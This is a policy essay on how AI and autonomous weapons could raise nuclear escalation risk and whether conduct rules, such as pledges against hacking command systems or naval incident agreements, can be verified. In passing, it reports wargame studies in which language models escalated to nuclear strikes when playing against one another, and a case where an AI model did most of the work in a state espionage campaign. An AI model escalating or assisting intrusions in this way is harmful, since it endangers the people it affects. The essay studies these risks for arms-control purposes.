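Klare feared that a state attacked by autonomous swarms could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. A commander might send hundreds of drones to find and destroy air-defence radars in an area. The drones recognise a radar by its shape or signals, which do not show whether it also warns of nuclear attack. If the enemy jams their communications, nobody can call them back. The enemy could lose several warning radars within minutes and would have to guess the reason.

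A pilot could also bomb the wrong radar, so this danger exists without autonomy. But autonomy allows more attacks at once and leaves people less time to notice a mistake.

In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, AI helped American and Israeli forces sort through possible targets. Singer says American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about 15 an hour. If one target in a thousand in a similar campaign against a nuclear power also served its nuclear forces, the list would include ten such sites, and reviewers who caught nine of them would still miss one.

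Nobody has tested how a government would react to such an attack. Russia's restraint after Ukrainian drones struck its bombers in 2025 is the closest evidence. The Chinese military is developing AI-coordinated swarms to overwhelm an enemy's defences, but Klare's scenario would arise in a conventional war between major nuclear powers, and no such war has happened.

The danger depends on what the attacker targets, so a rule on conduct addresses it better than a limit on drones. A state could own any number of swarms and still follow such a rule by programming them to avoid certain sites. But it would need to know which sites to avoid, and their owner might not want to identify them.

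### Machines reacting to machines

Two automated systems that each seem safe may still behave dangerously together. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) mentions the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of value within minutes. Prices recovered, but if defence systems reacted to each other in the same way, some of the damage would be permanent.

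Suppose two countries each have a system that responds to the other's last move with a set multiple of its force. Country A's system responds with 1.5 times the force and country B's with 0.6 times, so each full exchange multiplies the force by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the clash slowly dies down. Country B then updates its software, and its system responds with 0.8 times the force. Each full exchange now multiplies the force by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so after ten exchanges the force is 1.2¹⁰, or about six times what it was at the start. At 30 seconds an exchange, that takes five minutes, which is probably less time than either government needs to gather its ministers.

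Country B's system still responds with less force than it receives, so it would look restrained in the country's own tests. The danger comes from how the two systems interact. Singer points out that governments keep their military AI secret, and rival systems may therefore interact for the first time in a real crisis.

Payne's games provide some evidence that the pairing matters. In the same scenario, GPT-5.2 playing against itself never went beyond the first nuclear signal. When it played Claude, the highest move was a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland, and when Claude played Gemini, the highest was a threat against cities. Each pairing played this scenario only once, so chance could explain some of the difference. The language models also chose their moves at the same time, which is very different from two air-defence networks reacting to each other in seconds.

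Either country can stop the escalation in the example. If A's system responded with only half the force used against it, the clash would subside whatever B's latest update did. But restraint can lead to defeat. GPT-5.2 held back in Payne's open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models. A government that expects to lose by holding back will be reluctant to slow its systems down unless its rival does too. The danger comes from how both sides use their systems, and an agreement would have to make each leave time for a person to intervene.

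### Do automated nuclear threats work better?

A government might also automate part of its nuclear force to frighten its rivals. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would bring retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer would, in theory, gain the same advantage.

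They tested this with survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to its aid. Some versions of the threat relied on an automated launch system and others did not. The researchers compared how believable people found the threats and how willing they were to back down.

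All three studies produced at least some evidence that automation made the threat more credible or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". In August they stated the result more firmly in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), writing that the automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. They strongly oppose building such systems and worry that a government might be tempted to build one.

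The respondents read that the system existed, but a real government would first have to convince its enemy that it had built the system, turned it on and could not turn it off, which raises the verification problem again. An enemy unsure whether the system exists has little reason to back down. The Soviet Union's semi-automated system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, suggests how difficult convincing an enemy would be. It used sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. According to Horowitz, experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

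Perimeter is also a problem for Singer's argument that leaders will never give up the decision. Long explains that the Soviet leadership had no clear line of succession and did not trust its officers enough to let them launch on their own. A semi-automatic system could retaliate after the leaders were dead without giving anyone else the power to launch while they were alive. Long can imagine a similar ruler today preferring an AI copy of his own judgement to a human successor. Singer may well be right about a leader who is alive and in contact with his forces, but the Soviets built Perimeter in case their leaders were dead or out of contact.

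Much of this danger comes from what the rival believes. A convincing bluff could force it to back down, but if it did not believe in a real system, that system would fail to deter it and could lead to war.

### Can AI make a nuclear crisis safer?

The more than 60 experts at the Federation of American Scientists meeting did not settle whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely overall. They thought the question too broad and preferred to look at each use separately. Long's paper puts logistics, maintenance and the routine updating of codes among the safest uses. AI might help prevent mistakes like those the US Air Force made in 2007 in handling nuclear weapons and components. It could also find working routes for messages after an attack damaged the communications network, which would give leaders less reason to fear losing control of their forces.

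The use of AI in early warning is more contested. American systems already rely heavily on automation to process infrared and radar data, and Long suggests that AI could compare a suspicious signal with records of past launches and intelligence on the enemy's forces. He thinks the added risk of a false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk in the present system.

In the earlier example, a satellite blackout raised the chance that a nuclear strike was coming from 1% to about 8%. Suppose AI then quickly checks the enemy's missile bases and finds none of the usual preparations, a result ten times as likely if no strike is coming as if one is. This extra information lowers the chance to about 0.9%. The calculation assumes that the report is independent of the blackout and that the enemy hasn't faked the evidence. An enemy that had hacked the satellites might also have found a way to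 make its bases look quiet.

Faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide. If software cuts the time needed to check a warning from six minutes to two, they have four more minutes to discuss it or telephone the other side. They could also launch four minutes sooner. The software does not determine which they do, so military procedures matter at least as much as its accuracy.

In their reassessment, Scharre and Depp report that although nuclear AI is not a Pentagon priority, work continues on using AI to protect nuclear command systems from hackers. These tools could reduce the danger of the intrusions that worry Acton, provided they do not give hackers another way in.

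RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* recommends using AI further from command decisions, to run large numbers of simulated crises and test ideas about deterrence that rest on very few historical cases. GPT-5.2's behaviour varied so much across three studies that such simulations seem better suited to exposing hidden assumptions than to predicting what a government would do.

The Federation of American Scientists also warns that a tool introduced for a safe task can gradually be put to riskier uses. Software that sorts satellite images for analysts might start ranking threats, and later suggest responses, without anyone deciding that it should advise on nuclear war. The Federation recommends a new review, new tests and new authorisation before each such change. A government can require these steps of its own forces, but a rival would see only that the same program was still running.

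## What would rules on dangerous conduct forbid, and could a breach be detected?

A rule on conduct can cover weapons that are impossible to count, but it does little if nobody notices a breach. Klare put such rules at the end of a long process because he doubted that the major powers would accept them immediately.

### From unofficial talks to treaties

His sequence begins with research and publicity about how new weapons could turn a conventional war nuclear. Scientists and arms control experts from China, Russia and the United States would then meet unofficially (Track 2). Government advisers and former officials would join later meetings (Track 1.5), and serving officials would follow with talks on strategic stability. Next, governments could restrain themselves unilaterally and hope that their rivals did the same. Joint pledges would come after that, followed by binding treaties.

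Some of the early steps have been taken. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) came out of meetings between American and Russian experts that began in Moscow in 2019. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) presents the results of a similar Chinese-American project. Official talks have gone less well. A strategic stability dialogue that the United States and Russia began in 2021 met only three times before Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Péczeli's *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (2024).

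For some technologies, rivals may be able to do little more than talk. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, finds it hard to imagine a workable inspection regime for AI because its uses are so widespread. Rivals can watch a hypersonic missile's flight tests, but without spies they may not learn of an advance in AI or malicious software until someone uses it. He proposes that potential enemies discuss the routes to nuclear war and look for ways to block them. These talks would not require inspectors, and they could at least teach each side what a rival might be doing, short of starting a nuclear war, when a satellite stops working.

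Futter (2020), in *What does cyber arms control look like?*, is more hopeful about written rules if each covers a single issue. He thinks negotiators should start from a specific escalation risk and work back to an agreement. He considers cyber weapons too varied and secret to ban, but thinks states could declare certain targets or actions off limits. He concedes that detecting cheating and enforcing the rules will remain difficult, and may be harder than in nuclear arms control.

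Klare's three priorities for binding restrictions are narrow in this sense.

| Rule | Who could notice a breach | When | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks on nuclear command systems, by hackers or by missiles | The owner of the system | At once for missiles. For hackers, months before any damage, or never. | Expose the intruder, hack back or use force |
| No swarm attacks on missile submarines, mobile ICBMs and other second-strike weapons | The owner of the weapons | During the attack, or later for a submarine at sea | Retaliate with whatever survives |
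| Human control over automated decision aids | Inspectors, if the owner lets them in | At an inspection, or never | Protest, or stop complying |

### Which systems would be off limits?

Iore (2025), in *Attacking the Brain*, argues for a treaty to protect nuclear command systems. He compares the present situation to a world where people have agreed not to attack each other's bodies but have made no such promise about the ability to see, hear and decide. The drafters of a treaty would have to say which systems it covered, and Perkovich and colleagues offer four ways to do this:

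- The two sides agree on a general description. It might include command posts, early-warning satellites and radars, nuclear weapons, the links between them and even their power supplies.
- Each side gives the other a list of systems to leave alone.
- Neither side reveals anything in advance. A government that finds an intruder in a core system tells the state it suspects, which then has to withdraw or give a reassuring explanation.
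- Any of these rules applies only in peacetime.

All four have drawbacks. A description that includes power supplies could put much of an electricity grid off limits. A list shows a cheat where to look, and the state that writes it may be tempted to add conventional systems it wants to protect. Waiting to complain until somebody breaks in keeps the systems secret for longer, but the complaint then confirms that the intruder has found something important. A peacetime rule would lapse at the start of the conventional war Klare worries about, though it might keep hostile code out of the networks until then.

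Systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces are the hardest to deal with. If the pledge leaves them out, it permits the attacks on warning satellites that worry Acton. If it includes them, an enemy has to spare satellites that are helping to shoot down its conventional missiles. Including them would also encourage governments to make more systems shared, because they could protect conventional messages by sending them through a nuclear satellite. NTI recommends covering shared systems and separating nuclear from conventional ones where possible, but it accepts that complete separation would be expensive.

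A rule protecting satellites may be the easiest place to start. Perkovich and colleagues point out that a promise to spare certain satellites would not require either side to say where its nuclear command system ends. RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, also proposes a declaration against targeting satellites used for nuclear command.

Péczeli discusses a rule that would require the United States, Russia and China to keep their satellites a minimum distance from one another's high-altitude satellites. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have suggested 700 km, which a satellite approaching at 100 metres a second would take nearly two hours to cover. All three countries track objects in space, so the owner could see the breach in time to ask about it before an attack. The rule would not stop hackers, who can reach a satellite without going near it.

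### Spying and code planted in peacetime

A pledge could forbid only attacks, or it could forbid every intrusion, including spying. Futter suggests tolerating cyber espionage to concentrate on greater dangers. That is sensible for most networks, since no major power is likely to give up spying. But allowing espionage in nuclear command networks would defeat much of the pledge's purpose, because technicians who find an intruder cannot quickly tell a spy from an attacker. If all intrusions were banned, they could recognise a breach without knowing the intruder's intent, although they would still need to identify the intruder.

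NTI favours a ban on digital spying in these networks, at least in peacetime. It argues that neither government would lose much, because what spies learned there would be unlikely to settle a decision. This is hard to accept, since spies might be able to follow mobile missiles, and Perkovich and colleagues describe warning of a nuclear strike as especially desirable. A ban would deprive governments of valuable intelligence that they would need most in a crisis.

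The ban would still matter in peacetime because, as *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* explains, most cyberattacks need preparation inside the target's network. Code planted in peacetime has to stay hidden until a war comes. If a network's owner has a 5% chance of finding it each month, the chance of finding it within five years is 95%. If the code is very well hidden and the monthly chance is only 0.5%, the five-year chance is 26%. An intruder who breaks in during a war and needs only one month of access is much less likely to be discovered.

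Drafters would also have to deal with hostile code already in place when the parties sign. Neither side could prove that it had removed all of its code. A government that found some a year later might not know whether its rival had planted it before or after the signing, and some code may arrive inside a component long before anyone installs that component. The parties could set a deadline for removing the code and treat any found later as a breach, whatever its age. That would be harsh on a state that had lost track of an old operation, but would avoid an argument about dates.

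### Could retaliation enforce the pledge?

Acton concedes that nobody could verify a pledge of this kind in the traditional sense, but argues that "it might nonetheless be enforceable". The target would presumably scan its own networks continuously, so a state considering a breach would risk discovery and a response in kind. Klare repeats the argument more firmly, saying that each state would be able to detect an intrusion and retaliate. Acton says only that detection is possible, and accepts that an attack could go unnoticed until a launch failed.

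His proposal avoids one of the main problems with missile inspections, because each government searches its own networks and no foreign inspector learns its secrets. But a search that finds nothing does not prove that a network is free of intruders. AI may also be changing how likely a search is to find them. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Both intruders and defenders can use such models, so it is hard to say whether intruders have become easier or harder to catch.

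The threat of retaliation works if

*q* × *L* > *G*,

where *G* is what the intruder gains, *L* is what retaliation would cost it, and *q* is the chance that the victim finds the intrusion, identifies the culprit and retaliates. In an invented peacetime case, access is worth 10 and retaliation would cost 40, so *q* has to be above 25%. During a war the same access might be worth 30. The two sides would already be attacking each other, so retaliation might add only 20 to the intruder's losses, and even certain detection would not deter it. Acton's argument is therefore more convincing for peacetime than for the conventional wars in which he and Klare expect the worst danger.

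Responding in kind would also be difficult for a state that had followed the rules. It would have no code already in its rival's command network, and placing it there could take a long time. If it succeeded, two nuclear-armed governments would doubt their command systems instead of only one.

Experts disagree about what else a victim should do. Chatham House's *How to Deter Cyberattacks on Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2020) describes a survey of more than 80 people, most of whom saw a need for a code of conduct protecting nuclear assets. Some favoured hacking back, and some would allow a limited nuclear strike in response to a cyberattack. A Deep Cuts Commission paper quotes a Russian policy document under which Moscow could consider using nuclear weapons if an attack on critical sites undermined its ability to respond with nuclear forces. NTI wants both governments to stop threatening nuclear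 retaliation for cyberattacks, but it allows a possible exception for attacks that severely affect nuclear command or warning, which are the attacks the pledge is meant to prevent. Publishing the evidence or imposing sanctions would be safer, but neither is likely to influence a government that is already at war.

The victim might also accuse the wrong state. Perkovich and colleagues warn that an outsider could pose as China or the United States, and that either country could pose as an outsider or act through a proxy. A pledge between two states does not bind a third, though it gives an innocent suspect a reason to help find the real intruder. The American experts in their project wanted each government to restrain hackers on its territory and allies under its influence. The Chinese experts doubted that this was feasible in the political climate at the time.

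### Fewer blackouts, but more alarming ones

Even a pledge that everybody keeps has a cost. In the earlier example, a blackout of the warning satellites during a conventional war meant only about an 8% chance of a nuclear strike, because the enemy had other reasons to cause one. Suppose that a ban cuts the chance of a blackout when no strike is coming from 10% to 1%. The chance of a strike beforehand is still 1%, and a blackout still precedes 90% of strikes, since a state about to start a nuclear war will not worry about breaking a pledge. After a blackout, the probability of a strike is now

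(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0189 ≈ 48%.

In 1,000 such situations, false alarms fall from 99 to about 10, while 9 blackouts still come before a real strike. The ban has removed most of the innocent explanations for a blackout, so a leader who sees one has much more reason to fear a strike.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how leaders react. If they launched after 2% of false alarms without a ban, the 1,000 situations would produce about two mistaken nuclear launches. With the ban, they would make as many mistakes only if they launched after about 20% of false alarms. A government that expects to lose its arsenal might become that much more likely to launch. But one with submarines safely at sea has little reason to launch on a 48% chance, so the ban would probably make its mistakes rarer.

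A ban that leaders trust and the enemy ignores would be worse than no ban. There would still be 99 false alarms, but advisers would tell the president that each alarm meant a 48% chance of a nuclear strike, when the true figure was 8%. Governments that sign a pledge would therefore need to keep reminding officials that equipment fails, that other countries have hackers, and that the enemy may be breaking the pledge for reasons to do with conventional war.

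### Attacks on submarines and mobile missiles

Klare wants measures to prevent swarms of autonomous weapons from attacking a state's second-strike forces. It would be hard to agree on how many drones make a swarm or how much independence makes a weapon autonomous. A state would also be just as alarmed if a human crew sank one of its missile submarines. Drafters could avoid these questions by protecting second-strike forces from every kind of attack, but the rule would then restrict ordinary naval warfare. Some American and Russian ports host both nuclear-armed and conventionally armed submarines, according to Acton (2018). An attack on the conventional fleet there could break the rule by accident.

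The owner of a missile launcher on land would probably notice an attack immediately. A lost submarine could take longer to discover, since only the crew of an American missile submarine on patrol know where it is, and the owner would then have to rule out an accident. In both cases the breach does the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A government that has just lost half its mobile missiles has to decide quickly what to do with the rest, and the prospect of punishing the attacker later will not reassure it.

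It may be easier to limit the tracking that comes before such an attack. Chyba describes a possible future system in which large numbers of satellites watch a country's roads almost continuously and AI sorts the images. A launcher driving at 40 km an hour can move up to 40 km between hourly satellite passes, but only about 3 km between passes five minutes apart. The shorter interval would take roughly twelve times as many satellites, and other states can count satellites and follow their orbits.

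Chyba therefore considers a limit on satellite numbers technically possible. This would be a capability limit, so inspectors would not need to know anything about the AI that sorts the images. The United States would have to give up some hope of destroying enemy missiles before launch, which he expects to be politically difficult. Companies would probably object as well. In August 2019 about 2,100 active satellites orbited the Earth, and SpaceX alone hoped to launch 12,000 for its internet service, a type of business that a cap on all satellites would restrict. Capping only satellites with cameras or imaging radar would spare such businesses, but someone would have to check what each satellite carried.

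### Checking that a human is in control

Klare's remaining priority is to strictly limit automated systems that "inform or initiate" major battlefield decisions and keep humans in ultimate control. A missile looks the same in flight whether a person or a program launched it, so other states could not detect a breach from outside. Mittelsteadt has proposed a way for inspectors to check who controls a weapon without reading all its software.

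He notes that a machine such as an armed drone consists of many subsystems, including navigation, communications and weapons release. The parties would choose a few that AI must not control and open them to inspection as "verification zones". Everything else would stay secret in "quarantine zones", which inspectors would assume contained AI. To check a drone, inspectors would examine the weapons-release subsystem and trace its instructions back to their source. They could certify the drone only if every order to fire had to come from a human operator through parts they had inspected, and none could come from a quarantine zone.

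Designers could make this easier by sending all instructions through a checkpoint, a short piece of software that rejects orders from the wrong source. The checkpoint could also let an AI program pass target coordinates to the weapon but block any command to fire.

An owner could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. To detect this, the inspectors could record a hash of the code and compare it with a hash taken on their next visit, because any change to the code would change the hash. Hashes are more useful here than in counting exploits, because the inspectors have already read the code and only need to check that it hasn't changed. Inspectors could also look for specialised AI chips near the weapons controls, but Mittelsteadt notes that ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly.

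A drone could pass all of these tests even though its operator never made a real decision. The AI might choose the targets and the operator approve each one within seconds. Inspectors would correctly find that only a human could fire. They would also learn little from the tests about what happens between visits, and a government could install different software on the first day of a war.

Mittelsteadt's method fits decision aids less well because he designed it for machines like drones. A program that advises a president has no weapons-release subsystem, and its output is text or a map on a screen. Verification zones might show that the program could not send a launch order itself, but not how much its advice had influenced the person who did. A rule that only requires a human to give the order would permit every version of the electronic Black Book that Austin Long imagined, including the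 one that recommends courses of action.

Mittelsteadt expects many weapons to need redesigning because their subsystems are too closely connected to separate, and he warns that opening them to inspectors could make them easier to hack. Governments might accept these drawbacks for some drones, but it is hard to imagine them doing so for the network that carries nuclear launch orders.

### Would states sign, and would they cheat?

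Governments may want to keep these options for a war. Most of the American experts whom Perkovich and colleagues consulted thought it inadvisable or impractical to promise not to intrude into nuclear command systems. They assumed that China would start any conflict, and they wanted cyber operations available to limit its ability to escalate with missiles. The Chinese experts generally welcomed the idea, saying it would reduce the pressure on China to enlarge its nuclear arsenal and keep it on higher alert. But they doubted that China could attack American command systems as effectively as the United States could attack China's, so China would give up less.

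This is roughly what one would expect if Péczeli is right that arms control is partly a form of competition in which great powers try to preserve their advantages. She still suggests looking for opportunities like the one in the 1920s, when governments agreed on naval limits after tight budgets had already slowed their shipbuilding. The United States, for example, has decided not to put nuclear warheads on hypersonic missiles, so it would lose little by promising not to. A pledge on command systems would be harder, because the American experts wanted to keep the option. She also thinks Russia and China are unlikely to accept restraints while they believe they can win the competition.

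More governments might accept a weaker rule. Acton recommends that only a head of state or government be able to approve a cyber operation against another country's nuclear command system, and NTI would require the same authority as for using nuclear weapons. Nobody outside a government could check whether it followed this rule, but the government would benefit from following it even if its rival did not, because a junior commander could no longer start a nuclear crisis by mistake. Acton adds that planners should always give the leader at least one option that does not affect nuclear systems.

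Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on any AI agreement. They think China wants limits because it is behind in advanced AI models and chips and would gain if everybody else slowed down. As evidence of bad faith, they cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used an AI model to carry out 80–90% of the work against about thirty targets. The campaign took place only months after China's premier proposed a new international body for AI.

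Their argument is about AI in general and applies less well to a pledge on nuclear command systems. A state that secretly broke a limit on AI development might gain a lasting lead, whereas secret access to a warning network can end as soon as the network's owner discovers it. The United States would also keep defending its networks after signing. Cheating would still harm the honest side, which would have stopped spying on the cheat's nuclear forces and might miss preparations for an attack. The 2025 campaign is evidence that China would be tempted to cheat and that outsiders sometimes detect such operations and identify who is behind them.

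Vaynman and Volpe also object to conduct rules in general because a state can respond only after the damage is done. This is less of a problem for hacking if the rule forbids every intrusion, because planting the code is then already a breach, and the victim may find it months before anybody uses it. A satellite that enters a keep-out zone could give its target a couple of hours' warning. Missiles and drones may give only minutes, so a rule against using them on nuclear command systems would depend on commanders removing those sites from their target lists before a war began.

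## How have agreements on conduct fared?

States have signed several agreements that restrict their conduct but not their weapons. Some cover ships and aircraft, others cover hacking, and the latest cover AI. To judge each agreement, it helps to know what it forbade, how others could detect a breach, what happened afterwards, and whether the agreement caused it. Cause is usually the hardest to establish, because governments tend to sign when relations are already improving.

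### Ships that stopped bumping into each other

In the 1960s American and Soviet forces often harassed one another at sea. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes ships bumping each other on purpose and aircraft flying low over warships or making mock attacks on them. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making a pass at the American aircraft carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's whole crew.

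The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It required ships to keep clear of each other and forbade them to simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or shine lights on its bridge. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over the other side's ships. Each side had to give notice of dangerous activities, normally three to five days ahead, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, and it let ships keep spying on each other from a safe distance.

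The two navies could detect breaches without inspectors, because a captain whose ship had been forced off course could see which vessel had done it and usually photograph it. Naval attachés, the officers posted to each embassy, passed on the complaints, and delegations from both navies met every year to review them.

Within two years of the agreement, the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40, a figure that Pedrozo takes from Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. The drop is too large to be luck, because if incidents happened independently at an average of 100 a year, nearly every year would bring between 80 and 120. But the count depends on what the navies chose to call an incident, and relations were improving at the same time. Moscow did not answer American requests for talks in 1968 and took up the idea only in 1971, according to Bahney, Reiber and colleagues (2021), in *The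 Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace*. The improvement in relations that produced the agreement could also have reduced incidents without it.

Better evidence comes from the years when relations were bad. In the 1973 Middle East war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposite sides, but Pedrozo records no serious incident between them. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. American officials counted six Soviet violations in eight days and two more later that month.

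*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the head of the US Navy then considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. A legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then claim that the Americans had breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations. The delegation went to Moscow, turned down lavish outings and raised the incidents.

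In 1983 John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. This is stronger evidence than the falling total because it links specific complaints to specific changes. Lehman's administration also had little interest in flattering Moscow.

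The best-known clash of the later years was probably outside the agreement's scope. In February 1988 the cruiser *Yorktown* sailed close to Crimea to assert a right of passage through waters that the Soviet Union claimed. A Soviet frigate deliberately rammed it, causing minor hull damage and leaving two of the *Yorktown*'s missiles unusable, according to a message from the cruiser quoted in Aceves's *Diplomacy at Sea*. The agreement covered conduct on the high seas, where both navies had a right to be, and was little help when they disagreed about whether a ship could enter particular waters.

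The reviews continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records one held in Moscow that July, four years after Russia seized Crimea.

### Would the same rules work for hackers?

Bahney and colleagues think the naval agreement is a poor model for cyberspace. Every computer network belongs to somebody and sits on some state's territory, so they see no equivalent of the high seas. Two hackers who meet in the same network are unlikely to do damage by accident, as two ships might. They also know of no threatening encounter between one country's military hackers and another's strategic weapons, and therefore consider inadvertent nuclear escalation unlikely.

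The lack of public cases is weak evidence of how many there have been, because a government that found an intruder in its nuclear command network would have good reasons to keep quiet. But intrusions do differ from collisions at sea, because a captain who rams another ship can sink his own, while a hacker in a warning network takes no such risk. The danger to their own ships gave both navies a selfish reason to obey the rules.

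Pedrozo opposes an Incidents at Sea agreement even between the American and Chinese navies, partly because it would not cover civilian agencies or ships. Between 2005 and 2009, most Chinese interference with American ships and aircraft near China came from civilian agencies, such as the fisheries police. In March 2009, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels stopped in front of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, forcing it to make an emergency stop. A cyber pledge that bound only military units would likewise leave out contractors, who are harder to identify than ships.

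### A Cold War rule on command networks

The United States and the Soviet Union did once agree on a rule about interfering with command systems. In June 1989 they signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, which took effect in January 1990. Under the text in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), both sides had to take measures to prevent four things:

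- straying into the other's territory by accident or in an emergency;
- using lasers in a way that could injure the other's personnel or damage its equipment;
- hampering the other's forces in areas that both had marked for special caution;
- interfering with the other's command and control networks in a way that could cause such harm.

The definition of interference covered "actions that hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems that carry signals and information for controlling armed forces. It named no technology, so it would include hacking as well as radio jamming.

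Other clauses narrowed the rule greatly. It applied only in peacetime and when the two sides' forces were operating near each other. A Soviet ship that jammed a nearby American destroyer's communications could have violated it, but a hacker in Moscow who broke into a command centre in Nebraska probably would not have. Copying files was allowed because it injures nobody and damages no equipment. The definition of equipment covered ships, aircraft and ground hardware, but not satellites.

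The procedure for complaints may be more useful today than the ban itself. Personnel who detected interference and believed the other side's nearby forces were causing it were permitted to inform those forces. If the forces found that they were responsible, they had to stop quickly. The annexes listed radio frequencies for these messages and ready-made phrases, so that a pilot or captain would not have to improvise in a foreign language. A joint military commission was to meet at least once a year to consider compliance.

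This resembles Perkovich and colleagues' option of raising an intrusion with the suspected state instead of listing protected systems in advance. The 1989 text shows that two nuclear rivals could accept such an arrangement in writing, but not that it works. Even if few incidents followed, an obvious alternative explanation would be that the Cold War was ending when the agreement took effect. Jamming from a nearby ship is also much easier to trace than hostile code.

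### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The best-measured case for cyber operations is a promise that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), they agreed that their governments would not steal intellectual property by hacking, or knowingly help others do so, with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. They also set up a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue and a hotline for problems with either side's requests for help with investigations.

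The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Washington had long argued that states may steal secrets for national security but not to help companies, and the Carnegie Endowment writes that no Chinese leader had recognised this distinction before. Leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, made a similar commitment later that year.

The distinction made the pledge acceptable to both governments but also made breaches hard to prove. A victim can find out that someone copied its files, but not who later read them. Stolen designs for navigation equipment, for example, could help either an air force or a manufacturer.

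The security company FireEye had been following 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. In FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), it counted 262 successful break-ins by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, of which 182 were in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The number active in each month fell steeply:

| Period | Break-ins active | Source for the figure |
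|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 | FCW |
| Months before the pledge | Fewer than 30 | McClatchy |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | FCW |

FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) and McClatchy (2018) both took these numbers from FireEye. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90% fall in two years and said that China appeared to be keeping its word, according to American security executives and government advisers.

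The timing makes it hard to credit the pledge with the decline. McClatchy reported that the number fell from 72 at its peak to under 30 before the pledge, and to as low as six afterwards. So at least 42 of the 66 that disappeared, or nearly two-thirds, had gone before Obama and Xi made the pledge. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. It also noticed a further dip just before Xi's visit to Washington, and thought China might have arranged this dip to avoid embarrassment.

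The published figures do not show whether the pledge sped up a decline that was already under way. If there were 70 active break-ins in April 2014 and 30 in September 2015, the number fell by about 5% a month, and at that rate there would still have been 20 in May 2016. The actual number was below five, which would suggest that something changed around the time of the pledge. But the figure for September 2015 is "fewer than 30", which could also mean 15. In that case the earlier trend alone would have brought the number down to about seven by May 2016, and chance could easily explain the rest.

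FireEye preferred other explanations. Xi was bringing China's military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends. Researchers had exposed Chinese operations, starting with FireEye's own 2013 report on a unit of the Chinese army. The United States had also indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyberattacks, and shortly before Xi's visit he said publicly that the United States was preparing measures against China.

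FireEye's count is also not an exact measure of compliance, because it includes every successful break-in the company detected, against governments as well as businesses, whatever the purpose. Hackers who learned to hide better would have lowered the count without stealing any less. After the pledge, 13 of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group entered an American technology company in August 2015 and was still collecting data on navigation software there in March 2016, apparently to take it.

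### Did China go back to stealing?

By 2018 compliance appeared to be weakening. McClatchy reported in June that FireEye's investigators had seen a new surge of espionage against cloud providers, telecommunications companies and law firms. Such firms hold other companies' secrets, so one break-in can expose many victims. Reuters reported that in November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. But he added that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015.

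Both statements can be true, because a state that cuts its hacking by 90% but continues with the most valuable tenth has broken its promise and still done much less harm than before.

Outside experts disagreed about how clear the breaches were. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, found fairly limited evidence that any Chinese intrusion since 2015 had blatantly broken the pledge, and blamed the pledge's ambiguous terms. The Council on Foreign Relations raised the possibility that Beijing never intended to stop, only to avoid getting caught. If so, the twice-yearly meetings could not have helped much, because American officials could complain there only about intrusions they had detected.

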